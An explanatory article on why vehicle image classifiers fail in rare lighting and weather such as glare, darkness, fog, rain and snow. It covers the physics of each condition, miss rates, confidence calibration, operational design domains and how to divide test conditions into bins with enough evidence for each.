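# Failures of vision classifiers in rare lighting and weather, and why they are hard to vet

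## How a good average score can hide failure in rare conditions

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns labels, such as "pedestrian" or "lorry", to what a camera sees. It learns its rules from example pictures rather than having them written by hand. Most classifiers in road vehicles are detectors, which also locate each object in the picture, and the vehicle brakes, steers or warns its driver based on the result. A classifier can score well on ordinary images and still fail in sun glare, darkness, fog, dust, heavy rain or snow. Images of these conditions are expensive to collect and label, so anyone judging whether a classifier is fit for use, inside or outside the company that makes it, has few to test it with.

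### How engineers train and test a classifier

To train a classifier, people first draw a labelled rectangle around every object of interest in a large set of images. The classifier is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, that takes in an image and produces its own labelled rectangles. The training software measures how far these are from the human ones, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch of images. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained pedestrian detectors this way for up to 50,000 steps and kept the version from each run that scored best on a separate set of images.

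Testing needs labelled images that were not used in training. Feifel and colleagues count a pedestrian as found if the area shared by a predicted rectangle and the labelled one is more than half the total area the two cover. A labelled pedestrian with no such match is a miss, or false negative, and a predicted rectangle that matches no pedestrian is a false alarm, or false positive. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of labelled pedestrians.

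A detector gives each rectangle it predicts a confidence score between 0 and 1, and engineers choose a threshold below which the vehicle ignores the rectangle. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) note in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that a false alarm may cause an unnecessary slowdown, whereas a miss can cause a collision. They also found that a threshold chosen for one kind of weather does not carry over to another. They aimed to miss no more than 20% of objects with a publicly available detector. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% in real photographs of fog. With a threshold set on clear days, it missed 28 to 36% at night, and reducing night-time misses to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for any vehicle to act on.

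These percentages look alarming partly because they count misses in single images, where many of the labelled people are small and far away. A vehicle has more chances to find them as it approaches. The encounter is a more useful unit for judging fitness. An encounter is one meeting with an object that the vehicle must recognise, however many video frames show it. The miss rate per encounter is the share of encounters in which the classifier does not recognise the object in time, and it should normally be far lower than the miss rate per image.

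Leaving some pedestrians out of the count can also inflate a score. Feifel and colleagues note that the usual benchmark leaves out people who are too small or too hidden in the image, and that its rules can exclude a person standing directly in front of the vehicle. They propose separately counting clearly visible people within 22 metres, roughly the emergency stopping distance they calculate from 30 km/h on a slippery road.

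### An illustration with invented figures

In a hypothetical example, a fleet of vehicles has 1,000,000 encounters with pedestrians, 0.2% of them in dense fog. Its classifier misses 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 30% in the fog.

| Condition | Encounters | Miss rate | Misses | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 998,000 | 0.1% | 998 | 62% |
| Dense fog | 2,000 | 30% | 600 | 38% |
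| Together | 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 1,598 | 100% |

The overall miss rate is the average of the separate miss rates, each weighted by how often its condition occurs:

overall miss rate = (0.998 × 0.1%) + (0.002 × 30%) ≈ 0.16%

An assessor who sees only the overall average would expect about one miss in 625 encounters. In fog, the classifier misses nearly one in three pedestrians. Fog accounts for about 38% of all misses, though only one in 500 encounters happens in fog.

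The weights in this sum depend on driving conditions, not on the classifier. If the same vehicles moved to a valley where 5% of encounters happen in dense fog, the overall miss rate would rise to about 1.6%, ten times as high, with no change to the software. The average can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order. A rival that missed 0.17% of pedestrians in every condition would have a worse overall miss rate, but it would miss only three or four pedestrians in fog, compared with 600 for the first classifier.

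In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) added artificial fog and darkness to a set of road images and tested three detectors on them. To pass, a detector had to score at least 0.65 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The detector with the best score on the clear images, 0.782, dropped to 0.643 in one mixture of fog and low light, below the threshold. The other two, which had scored 0.734 and 0.699 on the clear images, still passed in that mixture.

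A random test would probably not expose the fog problem in the illustration. Among 10,000 encounters drawn at random, about 20 would be in fog. The tester should expect about six misses in fog and ten elsewhere, for a total of 16. If engineers fixed the fog problem completely, the expected total would fall to ten. A count of 16 commonly varies by four in either direction by chance, so the two totals are hard to tell apart. Looking at the fog encounters separately would reveal a miss rate as high as 30%, but 20 encounters are far too few to show that a miss rate is low.

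The invented share of fog is close to the real share in BDD100K, a public set of images from 100,000 driving videos. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the set as naturalistic, meaning that it records ordinary driving. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, counted its labels and found 13 foggy images among 10,000 for validation and 130 among 69,863 for training, which they judged too few to support a result. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, had earlier used BDD100K to compare clear, rainy and snowy weather, but used artificial fog. Rain and snow are more common in the set, each appearing in between 7 and 8% of the validation images. How rare a condition is depends on where and when the images were recorded.

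There is more reason to doubt the 30% miss rate. For *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them on real images of bad conditions. At night the detectors lost between 50 and 63% of their clear-weather score, which again combines misses and false alarms. In fog they lost at most 3%, although the score for people alone fell by 9 to 13%. This is weak evidence that fog is harmless, because the fog images contained only 238 labelled people and "fog" can mean anything from haze to a visibility of a few metres. To get a usable answer, testers have to count results separately for each condition bin, a defined range of lighting and weather such as fog with visibility of 50 to 100 metres, and this leaves even fewer images in each bin.

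### The curse of rarity

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the general problem. Dangerous events in driving are rare, and the situations in which they arise vary in many ways at once, so most of the data a vehicle collects contains very little information about them.

Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint distinguishes two problems that combine here. The first is what the mathematician Richard Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality", meaning that the number of possible situations multiplies with every factor that can vary. Li and colleagues encountered it on a small scale, where nine levels each of fog, darkness and rain make 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 settings, before anyone varies the road, the traffic or the pedestrian's clothing. The second problem is rarity. Even a very large dataset may contain only a handful of the events that matter.

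Liu and Feng analyze how this affects training. At each step, the software averages the corrections computed from a batch of images. Suppose the corrections from normal images cancel out on average but are individually as large as those from images that show critical events. Nearly all the fluctuation in the average is then noise from normal images. Liu and Feng prove that, under these assumptions, the variance of the average is at least 1/*p* times what it would be if the software set the corrections from normal images to zero, where *p* is the share of images that show critical events. This factor is 500 for the fog in the illustration, where *p* = 0.002, and a million for a one-in-a-million event.

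The assumptions are rather strong for a pedestrian classifier. Early in training, the network is learning from ordinary images what a pedestrian looks like, so the corrections from those images do not cancel. Later, once the network handles ordinary images well, the corrections may cancel, but they are also small by then. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold strictly in practice. The direction of the effect seems right, but the factor of 500 is not a measured value.

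Millions of test miles can fail to reveal a fault because nearly all of them repeat conditions the classifier already handles. As a vehicle becomes safer, it also becomes harder to improve, because it produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. The standard remedies for unbalanced training data, such as showing rare examples more often, fall short. According to Liu and Feng, they work for imbalances below about 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical perception often involves imbalances of more than 1,000,000 to 1.

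In the illustration, though, fog has an imbalance of about 500 to 1, which is not extreme by that standard. The ordinary remedies could correct it if someone collects the images. The extreme ratios arise when several unlikely events coincide, as when a classifier mislabels the same person in frame after frame.

Rarity also does not determine which conditions are difficult. Night images make up about 39% of the BDD100K validation set. Becker and colleagues ran a detector trained on general photographs on the dataset, and its pattern of misses and false alarms for vehicles shifted far more at night than in daytime rain or snow, where the change was about the size of the noise. Rarity explains why a failure goes unnoticed, but finding out which rare conditions cause failures still requires tests in those conditions.

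Training on critical events alone would remove much of the noise, but Liu and Feng acknowledge in their preprint that somebody has to define and find those events first. They warn that crashes are not enough, because near misses carry information too and much of the recording before a crash may carry none. They suggest three approaches, which engineers could combine: gather or generate more rare events, build models that generalise better from little data (people learn to drive in under a hundred hours), and make dangerous situations less frequent, for example with sensors along the road. The best-developed example concerns driver behaviour. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that simulated traffic, trained to produce dangerous situations, speeds up testing by thousands of times. That work varies what other drivers do, so it does not settle whether a camera image of fog, real or simulated,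 is a fair test of a classifier.

### Who supervises the vehicle and who can check it

A miss matters more when no person is supervising the car. A driver-assistance system may steer, brake and accelerate, but a person must watch the road and correct it, so a miss leads to a collision only if that person fails as well. This protection is weakest in conditions such as fog and glare, which make it hard for people to see too. US regulators have investigated crashes of Teslas under supervised automation in reduced visibility. A driverless system has no human supervisor. *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, Connected Automated Driving's summary of draft United Nations rules, describes an automated driving system as one that performs all the tactical and operational functions of driving while it is active.

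A maker can also limit where its system has to work through the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, lighting and weather in which the maker says the system is meant to operate. The law firm Sidley, in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft UN rules emphasize defining the ODD. If the ODD in the illustration excluded dense fog, the miss rate within the ODD would be 0.1%. The exclusion protects pedestrians only if the vehicle detects the fog and responds safely.

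In independent validation, someone other than the maker judges whether a system is fit for use, based on evidence the maker does not wholly control. Feng, in a research feature from Tsinghua University, expects governments and third parties such as insurers to help decide whether automated vehicles are ready for large-scale use. New international rules leave these outsiders heavily dependent on the maker. The UN adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). According to a session report from March 2026, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its reports from vehicles in service and its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

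The maker and outsiders are both short of data, but in different ways. The maker can search its fleet's recordings for fog, pay people to label what turns up, and run the classifier by itself on any image. But the misses are not marked in the recordings because, as Taylor and colleagues observe, a miss leaves no trace at run time. Somebody has to discover that a pedestrian was there. Tesla has proposed finding such cases by comparing what its software would have done with what the human driver did, a method it calls shadow mode. Liu and Feng found no details of it in the literature, so an outsider cannot judge how many failures it catches.

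An outside assessor usually has the finished vehicle, public images, and whatever information the manufacturer discloses. The public collections of real-weather images are small. Taylor and colleagues used one with 1,027 images of fog, rain, snow and sand, and Mahin and colleagues used one with 490 images of fog. These are enough to find large weaknesses in a detector that anyone can download, but the assessor can't run a manufacturer's own classifier on them without the manufacturer's cooperation.

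## How glare, darkness, fog, rain and snow lead to wrong labels

Light from a pedestrian has to pass through the air, the windscreen and the lens to reach a camera's sensor. Each pixel on the sensor measures the light that arrives during a short exposure. The camera turns these measurements into an image, usually with 256 brightness levels per colour, and the classifier calculates its labels from those numbers. Bad lighting or weather can leave no trace of the pedestrian in the image, or leave the pedestrian visible but unlike the people in the training images. More training can help with the second problem, but it cannot restore a person the camera did not record, so an assessor needs to know which has happened. A car can also make a mistake after a correct label, as when a Waymo car detected water on a flooded road and drove on.

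### Glare

A pixel is saturated once it has collected all the light it can hold. More light does not change its value, so a cyclist and the bright sky behind them can both appear the same white. Every sensor has a dynamic range, the span between the faintest light it can separate from its own noise and the brightest it can record. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) notes that headlamps and streetlights can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near them, which is more than most sensors can capture in one exposure. A low sun or the end of a tunnel causes the same problem by day.

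The lens makes this worse by sending some of the light to the wrong place. Dust, scratches and the edge of the lens opening scatter light, and some of it bounces between the glass surfaces. Modern coatings reflect less than 1% of the light, and stray light must bounce at least twice to reach the sensor, so Liu and colleagues estimate that any pair of surfaces typically contributes less than a ten-thousandth of the source's intensity. But if a ten-thousandth of the light from a lamp 100,000 times as bright as its surroundings lands in one spot without spreading out, that spot can still be ten times as bright as the surroundings. The lamp or the sun may even lie slightly outside the picture, as *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) points out for cameras in space.

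Stray light reduces the contrast between an object and its background by adding light to both. Suppose the background sends 2 units of light to the sensor and a pedestrian sends 1, so the pedestrian is 50% darker. If stray light adds 10 units to each, the sensor records 12 and 11, and the pedestrian is only about 8% darker. *FlareX* (2025) shows images in which flare caused a detector to miss bicycles and motorcycles, or to label bicycles as motorcycles. Removing the flare with software fixed these errors, so the images still contained enough detail to identify the objects.

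Saturated areas of an image are harder to repair, and the camera matters more than the classifier in these areas. Some sensors pair each large light detector with a small one that is 100 times less sensitive and still records detail where the large one has saturated. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, this design made a motorcyclist in front of headlights easier to see. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a sensor that resets to zero when full improved detection under extreme saturation without retraining. A glare test result therefore applies to one combination of camera and classifier, and an assessor should check whether the test images came from the camera fitted to the vehicle.

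### Darkness

Light arrives as particles called photons, at random moments. If a pixel receives *N* photons on average, the actual count typically varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. Liu and colleagues calculate that in large parts of a night-time road scene, a sensor with small pixels and a 16-millisecond exposure collects only a few dozen photons per pixel.

Suppose the road sends 36 photons to each pixel at night and a pedestrian in dark clothes sends 10% fewer. The difference is 3.6 photons and the random variation is 6, so no single pixel can reveal the pedestrian. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the variation to 0.6, which is enough to make a nearby pedestrian who covers that many pixels stand out, but not a distant one who covers only a few. In daylight, with 1,000 times as much light, the road sends 36,000 photons to each pixel and the variation is about 190, so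 the same 10% difference, now 3,600 photons, is obvious in every pixel. Real sensors also add electronic noise, which makes the night figures worse.

A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves across the picture. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 22 cm in 16 milliseconds and 56 cm in 40. Longer exposures also increase glare. Liu and colleagues compared a series of real night photographs with a matching simulation and found that riders became easier to see as the exposure rose from 5 to 40 milliseconds, but at 40 milliseconds flare from the headlights behind them spread over a significant part of them.

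### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the camera. They also scatter daylight into that path, which lays a pale veil called airlight over the picture. The standard formula for both effects is:

observed image = scene × *t* + airlight × (1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*)

Here "scene" is the brightness the object would have in clear air, *d* is its distance in metres, *β* is the density of the fog, and *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. A pedestrian and the road just behind them are at nearly the same distance, so both get the same amount of airlight. Subtracting one brightness from the other cancels the airlight and leaves *t* times the difference there would be in clear air.

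Li and colleagues used *β* = 0.06 per metre for their thickest artificial fog. The last column below is for a pedestrian who differs from the road by 50 brightness levels in clear air (an invented figure), assuming that the camera's levels rise in proportion to the light.

| Distance | *t* | Contrast left | Difference in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | exp(−1.5) | 22% | 11 |
| 50 m | exp(−3) | 5% | 2.5 |
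| 100 m | exp(−6) | 0.25% | 0.1 |

At 100 metres the difference is far below one level, so the camera normally stores the same number for the pedestrian and the road. Doubling the distance squares *t*, so a classifier that works well at 25 metres may detect nothing at 50.

Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of contrast remains, which is about 50 metres in this fog. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate that a vehicle travelling at 48 km/h on wet asphalt needs 51 metres to stop, with a reaction time of one second. To stop in time, it would have to recognise a pedestrian when only about 5% of the contrast remains. In their tests, mainly in simulation, fog and a low sun harmed detectors the most, and the harm was greater at longer distances.

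The formula assumes uniform fog in daylight. Real fog drifts in patches, and at night the vehicle's headlights brighten the fog directly in front of it.

Distance also makes people smaller in the image, so fog affects how well they are labeled more than it does for cars. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) published 4,006 images of Swiss roads in fog, darkness, rain and snow, and trained networks to label every pixel. They scored each category by how well the predicted area overlapped the true one. A network trained on fog scored 53.5% for people in fog, while one trained on snow scored 78.2% for people in snow. They attribute low scores for small objects in fog to weak contrast combined with few pixels.

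### Rain and snow

A large raindrop falls at about 8 metres per second, so it appears as a streak about 13 cm long in a 16-millisecond exposure. Wet asphalt reflects headlights and traffic lights, which adds a second set of lights to the classifier's input, and the reflections can hide lane markings.

Drops on the windscreen or lens can impair recognition more than rain in the air, because a drop that close to the camera covers a large part of the picture. Such drops block, deform or blur the scene behind them, according to *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* (2026). Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, measured the effect using a camera mounted outside a research car. In dry weather, a small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, found a pedestrian in 100% of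 video frames. In rain, it found the pedestrian in 8.3% of frames, or 41.6% when a jet of air kept water off the lens. The jet did not change the detector or the rain beyond the lens, so drops on the lens must have caused much of the loss. However, the test used only 100 seconds of video per condition and an old detector designed for speed.

Public image collections probably understate the problem of water on the lens. Sakaridis and colleagues filmed rain from behind the windscreen. Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) shot *MUSES*, a later set of 2,500 images with data from other sensors, through a water-repellent window that they wiped regularly.

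Falling snow blurs and covers the scene much as rain does. Settled snow changes the outline of parked cars and hides lane markings and kerbs, so *SnowyLane* (2025) proposes finding the lane from roadside posts instead. In the tests by Sakaridis and colleagues, networks trained and tested on the same condition scored lower on road and pavement in snow than in the other three conditions, probably because snow makes the two look alike. The networks scored higher on people in snow than in the other conditions, perhaps because a dark figure stands out against white ground.

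### Lost information and learned weakness

If a classifier misses a clearly visible pedestrian on a clear day after a snowfall, the cause is a learned weakness, because the light from the pedestrian reached the camera intact. In the 100-metre fog example, information was lost before it reached the camera, so no classifier could do better from the same image.

Learned weakness often comes from relying on the wrong clues. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, argue that common real-time detectors such as YOLOv8 depend on fine texture and clear edges because they work out labels from small patches of the image. Fog, glare and rain remove this detail first. A person can still recognise a pedestrian from a blurred outline, but a detector that has learned to look for the texture of clothing may not. Backgrounds can also mislead.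 If almost every car in the training images is on grey asphalt, the network may treat grey asphalt as evidence of a car, and snow covers the asphalt.

An assessor who has the images can start by showing them to people. For *ACDC*, annotators first labelled each image by itself. They then corrected their labels using the surrounding video and a clear-weather picture of the same place, and the dataset marks the pixels whose labels changed as unreadable. For the second pass, Brödermann and colleagues also gave annotators data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and from an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The annotators ended up with about 1.5 times as many labelled objects as they had from the image alone. The number of labelled pixels rose most in fog and at night.

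People can only roughly judge what an image contains by looking at it. On their second pass, the annotators also saw an enhanced version of the original image, so some of what they had missed was already in the original. A network may also detect differences too faint for people to see.

Another way to separate the causes is to retrain the classifier and test it again on the same images. If the score rises, the images contained useful information that the original classifier missed. Sakaridis and colleagues did this with one network design, DeepLabv3+. The table gives its average overlap score across 19 categories.

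| Training images | Tested in fog | Tested at night | Tested in rain | Tested in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, from another dataset | 45.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% |
| Fog only | 68.7% | 40.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| Same condition as the test | 68.7% | 59.2% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

Training on images of the tested condition raised scores by 23 to 34 points, so much of the original failure came from gaps in training. Training on fog images raised the score in rain by 13.5 points, more than half the gain from training on rain images. All the *ACDC* images come from Switzerland, so some of the improvement probably came from familiarity with the camera and the streets rather than with the weather. To isolate the effect of weather, an assessor needs a clear-weather score from the same camera and roads. Night remained the hardest condition even after training on night images, which is consistent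 with darkness removing information from the images but does not prove it.

Suitable training images can reduce a weakness that the classifier learned in training. When the image itself lacks the necessary information, the system needs a better camera, another kind of sensor, a lower speed or a narrower operational design domain. Making the image look clearer is not a reliable substitute. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) cites a comparison by Gupta and colleagues in which visually restoring bad-weather images did not necessarily give the best detection.

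Other sensors help, but more at night than in fog. Brödermann and colleagues trained networks to find and outline objects using a camera alone, and then using a camera with lidar, radar and an event camera. The extra sensors raised the score from 39.4 to 49.7 at night and from 46.5 to 50.3 in fog. Fog affects lidar too, and 22% of the labelled objects in the foggy scenes returned no laser light.

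### Why confidence is no safeguard

A classifier's confidence score can stay high even when poor visibility leads to a wrong label. Li and colleagues show a real night image from *ACDC* in which the detector Faster R-CNN labels a train as a bus with confidence 0.999. The detector located the vehicle almost perfectly, with an overlap of 0.917 between its rectangle and the correct one.

The way the detector calculates confidence explains how this can happen. The network gives every category a raw score and converts these scores into shares that add up to 1:

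confidence in "bus" = exp(bus score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all categories

If the raw score for "bus" is 7 points above that for "train", and every other category is far behind, the confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−7)), or about 0.999. This figure depends only on how far the score for "bus" is above the others. It does not measure how much of the vehicle was visible, or whether the network was trained on many images of trains at night. In an example from *GSRAIN* (2026), a detector labelled a nearby truck as a car, and its confidence rose as artificial rain grew heavier.

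Engineers can check a detector's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. About 80% of the rectangles with a confidence near 0.8 should be correct. Mahin and colleagues found large mismatches for two of their five detectors. For Faster R-CNN, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. For DETR, it rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. The gap stayed below 0.03 in every condition for the three YOLO detectors.

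A detector can be well calibrated and still miss many pedestrians. At night, YOLO11m, one of the YOLO detectors, had a calibration gap of 0.014, smaller than in clear weather, yet it missed 64% of the labelled people, compared with 45% in clear weather. As Li and colleagues point out, a detector gives confidence scores only to the boxes it draws, so an object it misses gets no score. A vehicle that slows down only when confidence is low would not react to the people its detector misses.

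Networks that label every pixel must give an answer even where the image is unreadable, and their confidence is a poor guide to which parts those are. Sakaridis and colleagues devised a score that rewards low confidence in the unreadable parts of an image. DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8% with its own confidence values and 70.0% when the researchers treated every pixel as certain. It would have scored 73.3% with perfect knowledge of which pixels were unreadable.

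### Measured drops on real images

Mahin and colleagues took their clear-weather training images from BDD100K and their bad-weather test images from *ACDC*. For each category, the table shows how much of their clear-weather scores the detectors lost, from the least affected detector to the most affected.

| Condition | All four categories | People | Cars | Buses | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
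| Fog | 0–3% | 9–13% | 0–11% | 0% | 0–12% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 21–27% | 6–15% | 51–68% | 2–39% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 1–11% | under 1% | 45–66% | 24–40% |
| Night | 50–63% | 35–49% | 22–34% | 77–88% | 73–91% |

The combined figure gives every category equal weight, even those with few examples. The night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, yet these two categories account for much of the 50 to 63% loss. The figures for people are based on 829 examples at night and are more useful for judging the danger to pedestrians.

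The results for snow also suggest that something besides weather lowered the scores. Snow in the air obscures a bus about as much as a car, yet the score for buses fell by around half while the score for cars hardly changed. Swiss buses may look unfamiliar to a detector trained on American streets, and it may mistake trams for buses because it had no category for trams.

### What large pretrained models have changed

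Developers can now start from networks that are much larger than the detectors in that test and already trained on vast collections of general images. Gohari and colleagues compared two of these, Co-DETR and SAM3, with the smaller YOLOv8 on 750 hand-labelled images of real roads. None of the three had trained on the roads in the test. The table averages their results over four kinds of route. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is stricter than the one Mahin and colleagues used, because it also rewards tightly fitting rectangles.

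| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 35.1 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Fog | 33.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Rain | 36.9 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| Low light | 39.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| No light | 25.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 |

All three models were tested on the same images, so the differences between their scores also help separate the two causes of failure. On the highway in fog, YOLOv8 scored 16.8 and SAM3 scored 55.7, so the images contained much information that YOLOv8 failed to use. Each model had its lowest score on the unlit highway, where YOLOv8 scored 12.9, Co-DETR 25.6 and SAM3 26.8. Gohari and colleagues attribute these scores to the combination of darkness and motion blur, which is the most likely case of lost information in their data.

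The large models are too slow to run in a vehicle, but their labels can be used to train a smaller one. The researchers had SAM3 label the rest of their images and trained YOLOv8 on those labels. Its average score rose from 34.2 to 50.2, with a gain of 32.7 points in direct sunlight on residential streets. YOLOv8 scored almost as high as Co-DETR without any change to its design, which casts some doubt on the idea that such detectors fail mainly because they rely on small patches. However, the training and test images came from the same collection of drives, so the gain on unfamiliar roads might be smaller.

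It is hard to judge from these scores whether a model is fit for driving. Gohari and colleagues consider SAM3's average of 56.1 too low, but SAM3 scores only 56.4 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, so the low figure may be due as much to strict scoring as to the weather. Each combination of route and condition also has only 30 images. On the campus route, SAM3 scored higher in fog (68.9) than in good light (49.6), probably more because of the objects in those images than because of the fog.

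*ICM* (2026) also reports a much stronger starting point on *ACDC* after switching to DINOv3, another large pretrained network. *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026) used large models to help train detectors for the *ACDC* conditions and improved them more in rain and snow than at night. One of its detectors scored 55.5 in snow, 38.8 in rain and 34.9 at night.

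General-purpose models that combine images and language also judge poorly how much a camera can see. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on real recordings that included rain, sleet, snow and fog. When asked whether an object was fully, partly or not at all observable to the camera, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered correctly 49% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 64%. When visibility was poor, GPT-5 chose a cautious action in 92% of cases and Gemini in nearly 100%, but they identified the object or area that posed the risk in only 53% and 68%. Gemini's results may be inflated, because the researchers used it to refine the questions and answers before people checked them.

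## Choosing the conditions to test and calculating how much evidence each needs

Understanding how fog or glare causes a miss helps an assessor identify which conditions to worry about. A test plan must also divide those conditions into bins with measurable limits, estimate how often vehicles encounter each bin, and include enough encounters to support a claim about the miss rate.

### From an operational design domain to condition bins

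The bins start from the maker's operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023), a standard for writing ODDs, divides operating conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), dynamic elements (such as traffic) and environmental conditions. Environmental conditions cover temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates (including fog, dust and smoke), illumination and connectivity.

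BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a British specification that informed the ISO standard, gives numerical values for several of these headings.

| Condition | Measure and levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | Light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above 100 |
| Snowfall | Light with visibility above 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
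| Fog | Visibility in metres, with no fixed levels |
| Ambient light | Day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux, "low-ambient" in between |
| Sun | Height above the horizon in degrees, and whether it is ahead, behind, left or right |

BSI withdrew this document in March 2025 and replaced it with a guide to applying the ISO standard, but the levels remain a convenient starting point. The withdrawn document also has a rule that is especially useful to an assessor. An ODD that lists a general heading includes everything under it, so a maker who lists "rainfall" without a limit has included cloudbursts. In one of the document's examples, a trial in a London park, the ODD allowed rain up to 10 mm per hour and light or moderate snow, limits that a tester can check.

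*A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) treats the level of detail in ISO 34503 as a drawback and proposes short codes, such as F for an ODD that includes fog. The codes make it easy to compare vehicles, but a tester still has to find out how thick the fog may be.

An ODD describes where a system should work but not what makes it fail. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which deals with hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle has broken, uses the term "triggering condition" for a specific feature of a situation that sets off hazardous behaviour. Examples include headlights directly behind a cyclist and water on the lens, which a weather report would not mention. The standard also notes that the optical properties of the windscreen can affect a camera. An assessor should therefore go through the known causes of failure and add or split a bin wherever a cause cuts across the weather categories.

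Experts' first lists of conditions to test are often incomplete. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) gives the example of an expert who might expect a lidar to miss objects because of reflections or obstructions, but overlook traffic density. It proposes testing statistically whether the recorded misses depend on factors outside the list, then having experts examine the relevant scenes.

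### Where to draw the limits

Visibility is the distance at which 5% of contrast remains, so the fog formula gives a simple rule for the contrast left at any other distance:

contrast left = 0.05^(distance ÷ visibility)

In fog, an object 50 metres away, roughly the stopping distance from 48 km/h on wet asphalt, keeps 5% of its contrast when visibility is 50 metres, 22% at 100 metres, 47% at 200 metres and 74% at 500 metres. Even a bin from 50 to 100 metres therefore mixes images whose contrast differs by a factor of four. If most of the test encounters come from the clearer end, the result will overstate the classifier's performance across the bin. BSI's heavy snow category, which covers all visibility below 500 metres, is far too broad, although the fog formula describes snow only loosely.

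Researchers have not settled on common fog levels. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses artificial fog with visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres, and *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) uses seven levels from 750 down to 30 metres. A fog result in one study may therefore have no counterpart in another. The 2019 study also found that detection worsened steadily as fog thickened but erratically as rain grew heavier. If that holds for real weather, a tester can estimate results between two fog levels more safely than between two rain levels.

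The table shows one possible set of bins for an invented ODD that covers town roads by day and night, rain up to 10 mm per hour, and fog with visibility down to 50 metres, but excludes snow.

| Bin | Light | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day, no low sun ahead | Dry or light rain |
| 2 | Low sun ahead | Dry road |
| 3 | Low sun ahead | Wet road |
| 4 | Day | Rain of 2.5 to 10 mm per hour |
| 5 | Day | Fog, visibility 100 to 200 metres |
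| 6 | Day | Fog, visibility 50 to 100 metres |
| 7 | Dusk or night, street lights | Dry or light rain |
| 8 | Dusk or night, no street lights | Dry or light rain |
| 9 | Dusk or night | Rain of 2.5 to 10 mm per hour |
| 10 | Dusk or night | Fog, visibility 50 to 200 metres |

Bin 10 is coarser than it should be because foggy nights are rare and splitting it would leave very few encounters in each part. Fog with visibility below 50 metres is outside this ODD, but it still needs tests. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions that occur where the vehicle will drive, and calls for scenarios both inside and outside the ODD. The tests outside it should check that the vehicle does not keep driving as normal.

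### How combinations multiply

Ten bins are a drastic simplification. Nine levels each of fog, darkness and rain make 729 settings, and adding nine levels each of falling snow and snow on the ground would make 9⁵ = 59,049. Li and colleagues reduced this to 4,201 by varying at most three factors at once and never combining rain with falling snow. They could run a detector on edited images at all 4,201 settings, but nobody could test that many on real roads.

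Some combinations of lighting and weather hardly ever occur. *Bridging Data-Driven and Knowledge-Driven Approaches for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2023) lists constraints such as heavy rain requiring a cloudy sky and thick fog or cloud reducing daylight. A tester can therefore leave out tests of bright sun in dense fog without losing much.

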